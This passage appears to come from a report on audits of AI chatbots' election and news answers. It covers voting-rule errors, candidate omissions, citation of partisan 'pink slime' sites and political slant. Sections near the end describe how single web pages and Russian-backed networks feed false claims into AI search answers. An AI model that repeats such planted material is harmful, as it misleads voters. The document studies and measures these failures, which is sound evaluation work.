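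This result differs greatly from NewsBench's 74%, though the two samples also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.5 did not have to find evidence, choose between sources or work out what was true on a given day. Even with the evidence supplied, it can be difficult to tell whether the evidence contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) found that an AI judge and a human expert differed most over this distinction.

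In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% could not be verified from it. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). But Comet had the highest share of fully supported summaries (42%), followed by Edge (25%) and Chrome (12%). Summaries were about equally accurate for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

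In the sample of 880 sentences, the most common fault was attributing a statement or action to the wrong person. Most of the unsupported sentences contained no made-up claim. Only nine did, about 1% of the sample, but each was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries had one.

"Accurate" here means faithful to the article, so a faithful summary of a false article would get full marks. But when one article gave the title of a chapter in Anthony Fauci's book as the title of the book, a summary sentence with the correct title counted as contradicted. Some sentences classed as unverifiable added correct background.

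Xia and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to rate the political slant of each article and summary on a five-point scale from very left to very right. Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a more neutral summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Edge gave a more neutral summary to 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no such difference.

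The browsers also toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, they gave more neutral summaries of 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6% of articles critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading a sample, the researchers suggested that summaries lose favourable framing more easily than substantive criticism, and that articles critical of Republicans tend to consist almost entirely of criticism. This may not fully explain the results for Edge, which described its own summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats.

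The slant ratings are less reliable than the accuracy labels. GPT-5.2 gave the same rating as a human grader 80% of the time, on a sample of only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. Rating errors can also make a summary look more neutral than its article when it isn't. For example, if GPT-5.2 wrongly rates a neutral article as left-leaning and correctly rates its summary as neutral, the browser appears to have removed a slant that was never there.

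Comparing the totals largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 rated 60.8% of the articles neutral, compared with 74.8% of Edge's summaries, 67.9% of Chrome's and 62.7% of Comet's. By that measure, Edge made the news noticeably more neutral, while Comet changed the overall balance very little.

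## Errors about voting rules, dates and candidates

Voting information is the clearest test of whether chatbots get facts right. The government that sets a registration deadline also publishes it, so graders don't have to choose between a BBC story and an industry website. Even so, the audits before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 found fault with from none to 29% of the answers.

### Why an official answer can be hard to apply

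The official answer can change during an audit. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary from 4 August to 21 July, and States United was asking chatbots for the primary's date in January and February. Court rulings can also change the answer. Since a 2025 ruling, Pennsylvania cannot reject an otherwise valid mail ballot for a wrong or missing handwritten date on the envelope. When ISD asked about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots in June 2026, all six chatbots gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both.

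A chatbot can't name someone's nearest polling place without their address, so the best answer is a link to the state's lookup tool. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers to States United's question about polling places, compared with 33.6% of its answers to the group's other questions.

Deciding how much a full answer should contain is the hardest part of judging these answers. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an ID number on their ballot papers, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked directly what happens if the number is missing, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. ISD also asked three broader questions about voting by mail in Utah. Only 9 of those 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of the 9 explained the signature check. Auditors who asked only the direct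 question would have concluded that chatbots handle this rule well.

Before grading, ISD's researchers wrote a full answer to every question, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes to the law.

### Errors that could cost someone a vote

In ISD's audit, five of the six chatbots gave an outdated rule for Arizona, stating that voters have five business days after election day to fix a mail-ballot signature that officials can't match. The limit for 2026 was five calendar days. Election day was Tuesday 3 November, so the correct period ended on Sunday the 8th, while the outdated one would have ended on Tuesday the 10th. A voter who trusted the chatbot and waited until Monday would have been too late.

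Chatbots often said that the witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over has been allowed to be a witness. A voter who follows the old rule still casts a valid ballot, but someone whose only available witness is registered in Wisconsin might give up.

An error that makes voting rules look looser than they are harms people who follow it. If it makes the rules look stricter, the harm is to people it discourages. The false claim that nobody in Franklin can register after 20 October makes the rules look stricter, as did the false claim about Nevada in 2024.

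A harm-weighted error rate would count each error according to how likely it is to cost a vote. One way to write it is

H = (1/n) × Σ aᵢbᵢ,

where n is the number of answers, aᵢ is the share of people asking whom the error in answer i affects, and bᵢ is the share of those people who act on it and don't find out in time. (An answer without an error adds nothing.) Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November. Suppose 40% of the people who ask plan to vote in person on the day, and 5% of them would rely on the wrong date until it was too late. The weight is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. For the Arizona deadline, suppose 1% of people have a signature problem and 20% of those would leave it to the last two days, which gives 0.2%. On these invented numbers, one wrong election day does as much harm as ten wrong signature deadlines, although an ordinary error rate counts them equally.

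Nobody knows the real values of a and b, because the auditors graded answers and did not follow voters. Graders judge whether an answer could mislead someone, which amounts to giving each error a weight of 1 or 0. The weights would also differ between groups. Someone who can't easily get to a polling place has fewer ways to recover from a wrong answer about absentee voting. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Generating Confusion* (2024), a study of chatbot answers about voting with a disability, warns that a wrong answer about something as simple as absentee voting could impede a person's right to vote.

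Small errors may also add up. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (AI Democracy Projects, 2024) suggests that a stream of partly correct answers could make voting seem so complicated that people stop trying. This is plausible, but graders can't detect it by looking at one answer at a time.

### The 2026 audits side by side

| Audit | Questions | Systems and dates | Graders | What counted as a fault | Rate |
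|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD | 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English | Six chatbots, June 2026 | Seven analysts, after a first pass by a language model | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Voting-logistics questions taken from Google's autocomplete | Seven AI products, October 2026 | Not named in the October summary | A stated fact that was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
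| States United, first round | Three questions in six states | Google AI and ChatGPT, September–October 2025 | The group's researchers | Any verifiable claim that was false | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | A wider set in three states | The same two, January–February 2026 | The group's researchers | Any verifiable claim that was false | 0% |

ISD's 29% figure comes from only 900 answers, which six chatbots gave to 15 questions for each of ten states, though news stories often report it alongside the study's total of 2,400 prompts. The other 1,500 prompts were the same questions in Spanish and the adversarial questions in both languages. ISD asked each question once, with web search available. It used an API for every chatbot except Muse Spark, which analysts had to question by hand.

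| Chatbot | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than −20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | more than −20 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | more than −20 |

In the middle column, ISD counted an answer as accurate only if it was also complete. Most of the answers that failed did so because they left something out. Each percentage is based on 150 answers, so the lower four have a margin of error of nearly eight points and are too close to rank. The gap between them and the top two is too wide to be due to chance.

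DeepSeek relied most on outdated information. It gave dates from the 2024 election in 15 answers and treated the coming election as a 2025 election in 36.

The results by state suggest two separate causes of error. In Arizona, the best chatbot got only 70% of answers fully right, and the worst scored 23 points lower. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. ISD interprets a failure shared by every chatbot as a sign that searches can't find up-to-date information, and a wide spread in scores as a sign of differences between the models. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) warns that when election offices don't publish good information in a form that software can read, chatbots still answer, using whatever else they have found.

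### Spanish questions and loaded questions

Across all six chatbots, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. About ten points of that 16-point gap came from answers that were incomplete or unclear, and the other six from answers that were outdated or wrong. On "Can I vote by mail?", only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 points lower than in English. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the gap.

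Valeria de la Fuente, one of the report's authors, has suggested that the models are less precise in Spanish because they have fewer sources, according to ISD. Answering without searching may also contribute. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Literal translation caused further mistakes, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

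Dewey Digital, the firm hired by Innovating for the Public Good, asked chatbots four questions in Spanish about Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

The chatbots did much better on ISD's adversarial questions, such as whether an FBI investigation confirms that there was fraud in 2020. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 1% of English answers and 2% of Spanish ones. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them. The chatbots did less well on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. But one of ISD's questions on that subject was how many other elections harvesting could have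 influenced "that we don't know about", and a hedged reply to that is arguably the honest one.

### The October figures and the companies' objections

Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered both candidates and voting rules in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. The 13.9% figure for faulty answers applies only to voting logistics in an October sample. Graders judged that 5.9% of the answers could make someone skip a required step, miss a deadline or turn up to vote on the wrong day. If all of those are among the 13.9%, about two in five faulty answers were potentially harmful.

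The rate varied widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner. If every product answered equally often, the remaining four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features) must have averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore not a good estimate for Claude, Copilot or ChatGPT. Claude also gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could have caused voters to miss them.

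Innovating for the Public Good published these figures on 26 October and promised a full methodology with its final report. It did not say how many answers about voting logistics the figures are based on, so the margin of error is unclear. The 151,872 answers cited in the announcement cover the whole project, most of which was about other topics.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in comments to NPR, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that its internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers similar.

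Anthropic's objection to testing through the API is reasonable as far as harm is concerned. On Claude's own site, people who ask about elections see a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, and answers from the API presumably come without one. A voter who follows the banner may discover a mistake in time. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the text, so the objection is weaker when applied to the error rate. ISD also found that Claude did much worse than ChatGPT, but it too used an API, so its result can't show whether Claude is more accurate on its own site.

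OpenAI's spokesman complained of an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". This seems to refer to NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. The complaint doesn't apply to deadline questions taken from ordinary Google searches. Microsoft replied only that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

### Why 13.9% and 29% do not contradict each other

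Most of the difference comes from incomplete answers, which ISD counted and Dewey Digital's 13.9% leaves out:

| Fault | ISD, June | Dewey Digital, October |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 13.9% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | not included |
| Described as potentially misleading to voters | 12% | 5.9% |

(ISD's total is 29% rather than 28% because of rounding.) The two audits nearly agree on outdated and inaccurate answers, but partly by luck. ISD chose states with recent changes, lawsuits and disputes, and wrote more than half of its questions about each state's peculiarities. Its questions were probably harder than Dewey Digital's, which came from popular autocomplete searches. But Dewey Digital also tested Copilot, which did badly and which ISD didn't test. These two differences may have roughly cancelled out.

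The results in the bottom row differ because ISD treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, while Dewey Digital counted only errors with a practical consequence. ISD acknowledges that some of the false statements it counted were immaterial to the question.

ISD is less clear about incomplete answers. Its grading rules define them as answers that get the main point right but could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away at the polls. By that definition, all 29% could make someone lose their vote. Yet ISD's summary limits that risk to the 12% and describes the rest as lacking useful information. Some of its examples left out a deadline the user had asked about, while others omitted only a helpful detail. The share of answers that could make someone lose their vote may therefore be well above 12% or somewhat below it.

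Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. That rate is higher than either of the other two, but it covers election questions of all kinds and counts any false claim, however minor.

### Who is on the ballot

Candidate lists are particularly easy to get wrong by omission, even when every name given is correct. In the second round of States United's audit, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, 35.7% of those for attorney general and 28.6% of those for secretary of state. Google's AI did so in 42.9% to 44.4% of its written summaries, depending on the office.

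These figures come from very few answers. The published percentages are consistent with each other if 88.9% means 16 of 18 answers. The figures also depend on how many people are running, since one missing name makes a list incomplete. A chatbot that includes each candidate with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, will name both of two candidates 81% of the time but all of nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor, with more still filing, and every answer about that race was incomplete, compared with 44.4% of answers for Pennsylvania.

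States United regards this as a structural weakness, because chatbots search the web only occasionally while candidates keep joining and leaving the race. The audit's timing made the problem look worse than it would be in October, when the candidate list has been final for weeks. An incomplete list can affect the choice people think they have, although it doesn't stop anyone from voting and the ballot shows every name. Thania Sanchez, who heads research at States United, told CyberScoop that a chatbot may name the Republican and the Democrat but omit third-party candidates, so the voter believes that only two people are running.

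Dewey Digital's questions about candidates covered their policies, backgrounds and controversies as well as their names. Across all its questions, including those on voting rules, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

### The tests from 2024

In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had experts rate 130 answers from GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and Mixtral, which answered without searching the web. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate, and that they rated more than a third as incomplete, harmful or both. Llama 2 invented a way for Californians to vote by text message, which no state allows.

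With about 26 answers per model, the margins of error were wide, but the models clearly differed. About 20% of GPT-4's answers were inaccurate, compared with more than 60% for each of Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The raters did not limit inaccuracy to simple errors such as wrong dates. They also objected when Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" without mentioning that official reviews had upheld the result.

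For *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, the Reuters Institute tested three chatbots on 100 questions about that year's UK general election. The best two answered 78% and 83% correctly. The Institute also cites the German investigative outlet Correctiv, which found wrong political information and invented sources in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 before the European elections.

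### Whether chatbots have improved

Today's chatbots almost certainly make fewer errors about voting than those of 2024, if only because they can look up a deadline that has changed since their training. But comparing the error rates of about 50% in 2024 and 13.9% in 2026 doesn't show how much they have improved, because the two rates are based on different questions, graders and definitions. The 2024 average also depended heavily on which models the researchers chose. Comparing GPT-4 alone, at about 20%, with ChatGPT in October 2026, at about 10%, would give a much smaller fall.

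States United's two rounds come closer to a fair comparison, since the same group tested the same two products a few months apart. But Google's fall to 0% is partly due to a change of format. From about 2 February, Google's AI often responded to election questions with a nine-word introduction and a list of links, which made no claims about voting and so couldn't contain false ones. All 79 answers from one of the two Google set-ups took this form, as did many from the other.

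ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its result is more informative. The published percentages imply that it gave about 160 answers in the second round. When an audit finds no errors in n independent answers, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, because a rate that high would produce no errors about 5% of the time. For 160 answers, the limit is 1.9%, though it should be higher here because the researchers asked the same questions repeatedly. Even so, the drop from 8.2% to zero is unlikely to be luck alone. The second round also repeated all three questions from the first, in three of the same six states, so a switch to easier questions can't fully explain the drop.

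The improvement doesn't extend to every voting question. In June, ISD found outdated or inaccurate answers from all six chatbots it tested, including GPT-5.5, and in October Dewey Digital found the same problems in one in ten of ChatGPT's answers. States United probably got better results because its questions, such as how to register and when the general election is, were easier than ISD's about signature checks and provisional ballots, not because ChatGPT had become worse since February.

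ISD's figures may already be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have formed partnerships with Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, and ISD notes that its June test may not fully reflect these partnerships. A researcher could measure progress since then by putting ISD's published questions to the current chatbots and grading the answers by the same rules with an updated answer key. For a comparison with 2024, the best starting point is the record Cen and colleagues built by asking 12 models the same questions almost every day.

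## Which sources chatbots cite

A voter who doubts a chatbot's answer can check its links. For a registration deadline, the best link is usually the state's own website. One official page rarely answers questions about candidates, so a chatbot has to choose among newspapers, campaign sites, advocacy groups and sites that exist mainly to influence chatbots.

### Four tests of a citation

An auditor can ask whether an answer cites anything, whether the cited page supports the claim, whether the source is reliable, and whether the answer discloses any political interest behind the source. An answer can pass some of these tests and fail others.

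Suppose a user asks how Dana Reed, a state senator running for governor of Franklin, voted on the bill that changed the online registration deadline. The chatbot correctly answers that Reed voted against it. The table shows four ways the chatbot might source this answer. The *Franklin Courier* is an invented website that looks like a local newspaper but belongs to a group campaigning against Reed.

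| Source given in the answer | Page supports the claim? | Reliable source? | Interest disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – |
| The legislature's home page | No | Yes | Nothing to disclose |
| A *Courier* article about the vote | Yes | No | No |
| The same article, with a note on who owns the site | Yes | No | Yes |

An audit of factual errors would find none in any of the four answers. A chatbot can also use a respectable source and still give a false answer, as when Copilot relied on an old news story and said that NATO had 30 members.

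Citation support can be measured as the share of an answer's claims that have a supporting citation, or as the share of its citations that support the claim beside them. An answer with ten claims and only one citation, which supports its claim, scores 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Hagar notes that early audits of AI search found citations that did not support the statements they accompanied. The EBU's 31% figure for significant sourcing problems includes both this failure and missing links, so it doesn't show how common each was.

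### How NewsBench scores sources

NewsBench focuses on the types of sources an answer cites. A language model lists the sources in each answer, and an AI judge sorts them into six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal. The judge also flags media outlets that lack editorial independence from a state, such as Russia's RT, China's Xinhua and Al Jazeera, though some auditors would not put Al Jazeera in the same category as RT. It does not flag official records on government websites or independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. A fixed formula then converts the types and flags into a score from 0 to 100.

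Experts agreed with each other much more when classifying sources than when checking facts. On a test set of about 150 items, Wilde and colleagues report an alpha of 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for whether the source was state-controlled, compared with 0.39 for whether claims were true. The AI judge chose the same source type as the experts 79% of the time and agreed with them on state control 97% of the time.

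However, a source's type is only a rough guide to its reliability. The *Courier* might count as journalistic, and the flag would not apply to it because no state controls it. The score also doesn't yet penalise invented sources or sources writing outside their field, though Wilde and colleagues plan to add both penalties.

The average excludes answers without sources, which can favour a chatbot that cites less often. Suppose one chatbot cites excellent sources in five of ten answers, scoring 90 on each, and cites nothing in the rest. Its average is 90. A second chatbot also scores 90 on five answers, but cites mediocre sources in the other five and scores 60 on each. Its average is 75, although it gave readers sources to check in every answer.

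The four models tested in May 2026 ranked quite differently on sources and on accuracy:

| Model | Average source score | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% |

Claude cited the best sources but gave far more answers with errors than GPT-5.5. A chatbot can misread a good page, or cite it for one claim and make other claims from its training.

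Wilde and colleagues conclude that auditors should report source quality and accuracy separately. Four models are too few to show how the two are related in general. It would be more informative to check whether a single chatbot's answers contain fewer errors when their sources are better.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

There are many sites like the *Courier*. Journalism watchdogs call them "pink slime", after a meat by-product that can make beef seem better than it is, according to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*. The term covers sites with a partisan purpose that present themselves as independent local news, so it doesn't include openly conservative or progressive magazines.

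Both sides of American politics have used pseudo-news sites. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre, describes Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 sites. The New York Sun reports that the network championed conservative candidates. Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2022), in *New Entry Joins "Pink Slime" Pseudo-News Sweepstakes*, describe five sites that promoted Democrats in battleground states and also ran harmless local stories, including one on the best lakes to visit in Pennsylvania.

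NewsGuard's September 2026 audit measured how often chatbots cite pink slime sites. Its analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and based their questions on the sites' recent coverage of midterm candidates and issues. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, and 48.2% of those cited at least one pink slime site, according to the analysts' Politico article, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

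| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 questions per chatbot. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is too wide to be plausibly due to chance, but the five chatbots in between are too close together to rank.

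The overall rate of 48.2% is high because NewsGuard asked only about things that a pink slime site had recently covered, so such a site was likely to have a relevant page. If these sites covered one in twenty of the subjects that voters ask about, and chatbots never cited them on anything else, the rate across all voters' questions would be about 2.4%. The one in twenty is invented, and nobody seems to know the real share. The 48.2% does show that chatbots often fail to screen these sites out when they turn up.

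Only one answer mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. NewsGuard reports this as one in 168 answers, but only 81 answers cited a partisan site, so one in 81 is the more relevant figure.

Readers can learn little about who runs the sites from their names. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes two that targeted Alaska's Senate race. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with Republicans. The Juneau Independent, which has no connection with The Alaska Independent, reported in August who was behind both sites, well before NewsGuard published its audit.

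Chatbots cited left-leaning pink slime sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard cautions that the gap may be due more to how often the progressive sites publish than to political bias in the chatbots. A site with more articles has more chances to match a search, so the gap by itself is weak evidence of bias.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells ratings of news sources, and its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The finding that chatbots don't warn readers about partisan sources gives those readers a reason to buy the extension. The counts may still be right, but a replication by a group without that interest would be more persuasive.

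### What a partisan source does to an answer

An answer that cites a pink slime site can still be accurate. The *Courier* was right about Reed's vote, and a partisan site has good reason to report accurately on an opponent's unpopular decisions.

A chatbot's choice of sources can still make its answer slanted. Suppose Reed supported the later deadline but voted against the bill because it also closed polling places. If the *Courier* leaves this out and the chatbot relies only on the *Courier*, every statement in the answer will be true, but the reader will think Reed wanted to make registration harder. A chatbot that also read an independent newspaper might have included the reason.

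NewsGuard's most worrying figure may therefore be the 7.7% of answers, about 13 in all, that cited only pink slime sites in the text, although other links appeared in a list at the end. The analysts write that voters are getting partisan talking points disguised as neutral summaries. That may be true of some answers, but counting citations can't show how many, because a citation counts the same whether the chatbot took a single date from a partisan page or adopted the page's whole argument.

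A direct test would have a chatbot answer each question twice, once with a partisan page among its search results and once without it. Graders who didn't know which was which could then compare the answers for errors and slant.

### How little it takes to become a source

A single website can change what chatbots tell people. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic information about Lloyd and missed his focus on small businesses. After he published questions and answers on his campaign site, the chatbots began connecting his personal history with his policy goals. Their answers probably became more informative, but they also repeated what Lloyd had written about himself.

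Made-up claims can spread in the same way. According to Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*, a journalist claimed in a single blog post to be a champion hot-dog eater, and Google's AI search features repeated the claim within 24 hours. Presumably no other page covered the subject, so nothing contradicted the post.

A site can also become a major source on a subject that many others cover. The Ballot Brief is an election reference site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes results from Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established nonprofit voter guides, but in the second round of tests often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

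ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief much less often than Copilot did, but it cited pink slime sites more often than Copilot in NewsGuard's audit. Although the two tests used different questions, the results suggest that how often a chatbot cites one kind of dubious site is a poor predictor of how often it will cite another. Each company's search system ranks pages differently, so a site may rank high in one and low in another.

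### Whether chatbots repeat known false claims

NewsGuard also runs a recurring test of whether chatbots repeat false claims already circulating. In 2025, leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Gadget Review. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, so the 35% figure is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

TIME reported in its AI newsletter that the increase came as chatbots gained web search. Search makes chatbots much more accurate on ordinary news, but it also exposes them to false claims about recent events. A chatbot without search has no information about a rumour that started last week, and it may say so. With search, it can find the pages spreading the rumour.

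The overall rate overstates the everyday risk, because most questions have nothing to do with a hoax and NewsGuard mixes innocent prompts with leading and malign-actor ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of answers to innocent prompts, 30% to leading prompts and 65% to malign-actor prompts. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35%, but someone who asks an honest question about the claim has a 10% chance of getting an answer that repeats it.

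This matters less for the comparison over time, provided that NewsGuard kept the same mix of prompts and the claims were about equally hard to debunk. But old hoaxes attract fact-checks, so the claims have to change each round, and part of any rise or fall may come from the choice of claims.

### Russian material in chatbot answers

Some of the false claims come from organised campaigns. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories from a network of 167 sites that posed as local news outlets and served Russian interests. The chatbots repeated the network's false stories in a third of their answers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the network.

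In March 2025, NewsGuard reported on a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which publishes falsehoods across the web. The network aims to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines, often mainly so that AI models will absorb their claims.

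Sceptics accept that chatbots sometimes cite these sites but doubt that the campaigns are the main reason. They think the greater problem is the uneven quality of information online. If no reliable outlet has written about an obscure claim, a search for it will return whatever exists, which may be a Russian site. On this view, a chatbot's reliance on English pages for questions in Hindi is a milder result of the same shortage.

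If flooding the web works by volume, Russian pages should turn up even on subjects that reliable outlets have covered thoroughly. If the main cause is a shortage of good pages, those Russian pages should appear mostly in answers to narrow questions about claims that reliable outlets have ignored. NewsGuard's prompts can't show which explanation is right, because they are all about false claims, where good pages are most likely to be scarce. An auditor would need to add ordinary questions about the same events and record how many reliable pages each search returned.

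The best remedy depends on the answer. AI companies can block a known network, but blocking does little if the next search finds another bad page. If good pages are scarce, news outlets and fact-checkers would help more by writing about neglected claims, including ones they might consider too obscure to cover.

For a newly invented story, the explanations largely overlap. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Reliable outlets can't debunk an accusation before someone invents it, so whoever invents one also creates the shortage of good pages, at least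 until journalists respond.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots can give such campaigns more credibility than a social media post could. This is plausible, since a chatbot's answer doesn't look like propaganda. But a case like this shows only that the tools repeated the claims, not how many voters saw or believed them.

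### What models choose from a balanced set of results

A chatbot may cite a poor source because of what the search engine found or because of what the model selected from the results. Hagar's October 2026 experiment isolated the model's selection by giving every model the same ten search results for a question. Nine came from a balanced mix of publishers, and one contained a false or conspiratorial claim. Each result showed a title, a link and the first 40 words, and the models could open the full text. Hagar shuffled the order between repetitions so that no article always came first.

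The main experiment was about memory, but the answers without memory show what the models chose by default. The three Claude models cited 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten articles on average, while OpenAI's three models cited 2.6 to 3.1. A model that cites more articles has more chances to include the false one. A model that chose k of the ten at random would include it with probability k/10.

| Company | Articles cited per answer | False article cited, if chosen at random | False article actually cited |
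|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three models) | 6.4–7.3 | 64–73% | 6–26% |
| OpenAI (three models) | 2.6–3.1 | 26–31% | 0% |

All six models therefore avoided the false article to some extent, and OpenAI's avoided it completely. Claude may have cited the article in some answers to criticise its claim, since Hagar counted those citations too. The models rarely cited the false articles early in an answer. The memory about distrusting the mainstream media raised the share of answers citing a false article by 6.3 percentage points across the six models, but the share citing one among the first three sources rose by only 0.7 points, and the share citing one first did not rise.

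To measure political balance, Hagar looked at the first three articles cited in each answer and calculated

(R − L)/n,

where R and L are the numbers from right-leaning and left-leaning publishers and n is the number of articles counted, up to three. The result runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). Without memory, every model leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In an answer with three citations, −0.36 means about one more left-leaning article than right-leaning ones. At −0.10, there is one extra left-leaning article in roughly every three answers.

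The pool held equal numbers of articles from each side, so the number available cannot explain this lean, though it might in NewsGuard's audit. The articles may still have differed in quality or relevance. For the question about election fraud, the pool included the Brennan Center for Justice on the left and American Thinker, an opinion site, on the right. A model that selected research over commentary would have leaned left on that question even if the sources' politics had no effect on its choices.

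The right-leaning articles may also have been a worse match for the questions. Hagar took most of the pool from pages that real AI systems had cited, but three of the five questions had too few right-leaning pages, so Hagar searched for five more. Real search systems had not chosen those five, perhaps because they were less relevant.

The other possible explanation for the leftward lean is that models favor certain publishers. Hagar cites controlled experiments in which a publisher's identity affected how often models cited it, even when several outlets had covered the story. Swapping publishers' names between articles in the pool without changing the text would show how much of the lean comes from the names.

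## What political neutrality means

Auditors who define political neutrality differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot answers. For example, when Hagar gave six models a balanced set of search results, all of them cited more left-leaning than right-leaning publishers. People who think neutrality means giving both sides equal space would call that bias, while those who think it means following the evidence would first ask whether the left-leaning articles were better.

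### Five definitions and three questions

At least five definitions are in use:

| Definition | A chatbot is neutral if |
|---|---|
| No stance | it endorses no position on a political question |
| Equal space | it gives each side's case the same room |
| Weight by evidence | it gives each view weight in proportion to the evidence for it |
| Even-handedness | it handles requests that differ only in their political side equally well and equally willingly |
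| Perceived fairness | people of both parties rate its answers as fair to about the same degree |

An auditor can check whether a single answer takes a stance, gives each side equal space or fits the evidence. Checking for even-handedness requires at least two answers, such as an essay for tariffs and one against them. Measuring perceived fairness requires a panel of people to rate the answers, and their ratings can change even if the answers stay the same.

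Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US presidential election, and it answers Joe Biden. When asked whether tariffs raise prices, it says they usually do for the taxed goods, though by varying amounts. When asked whether abortion should be legal, it presents the main arguments on each side at equal length without giving a verdict.

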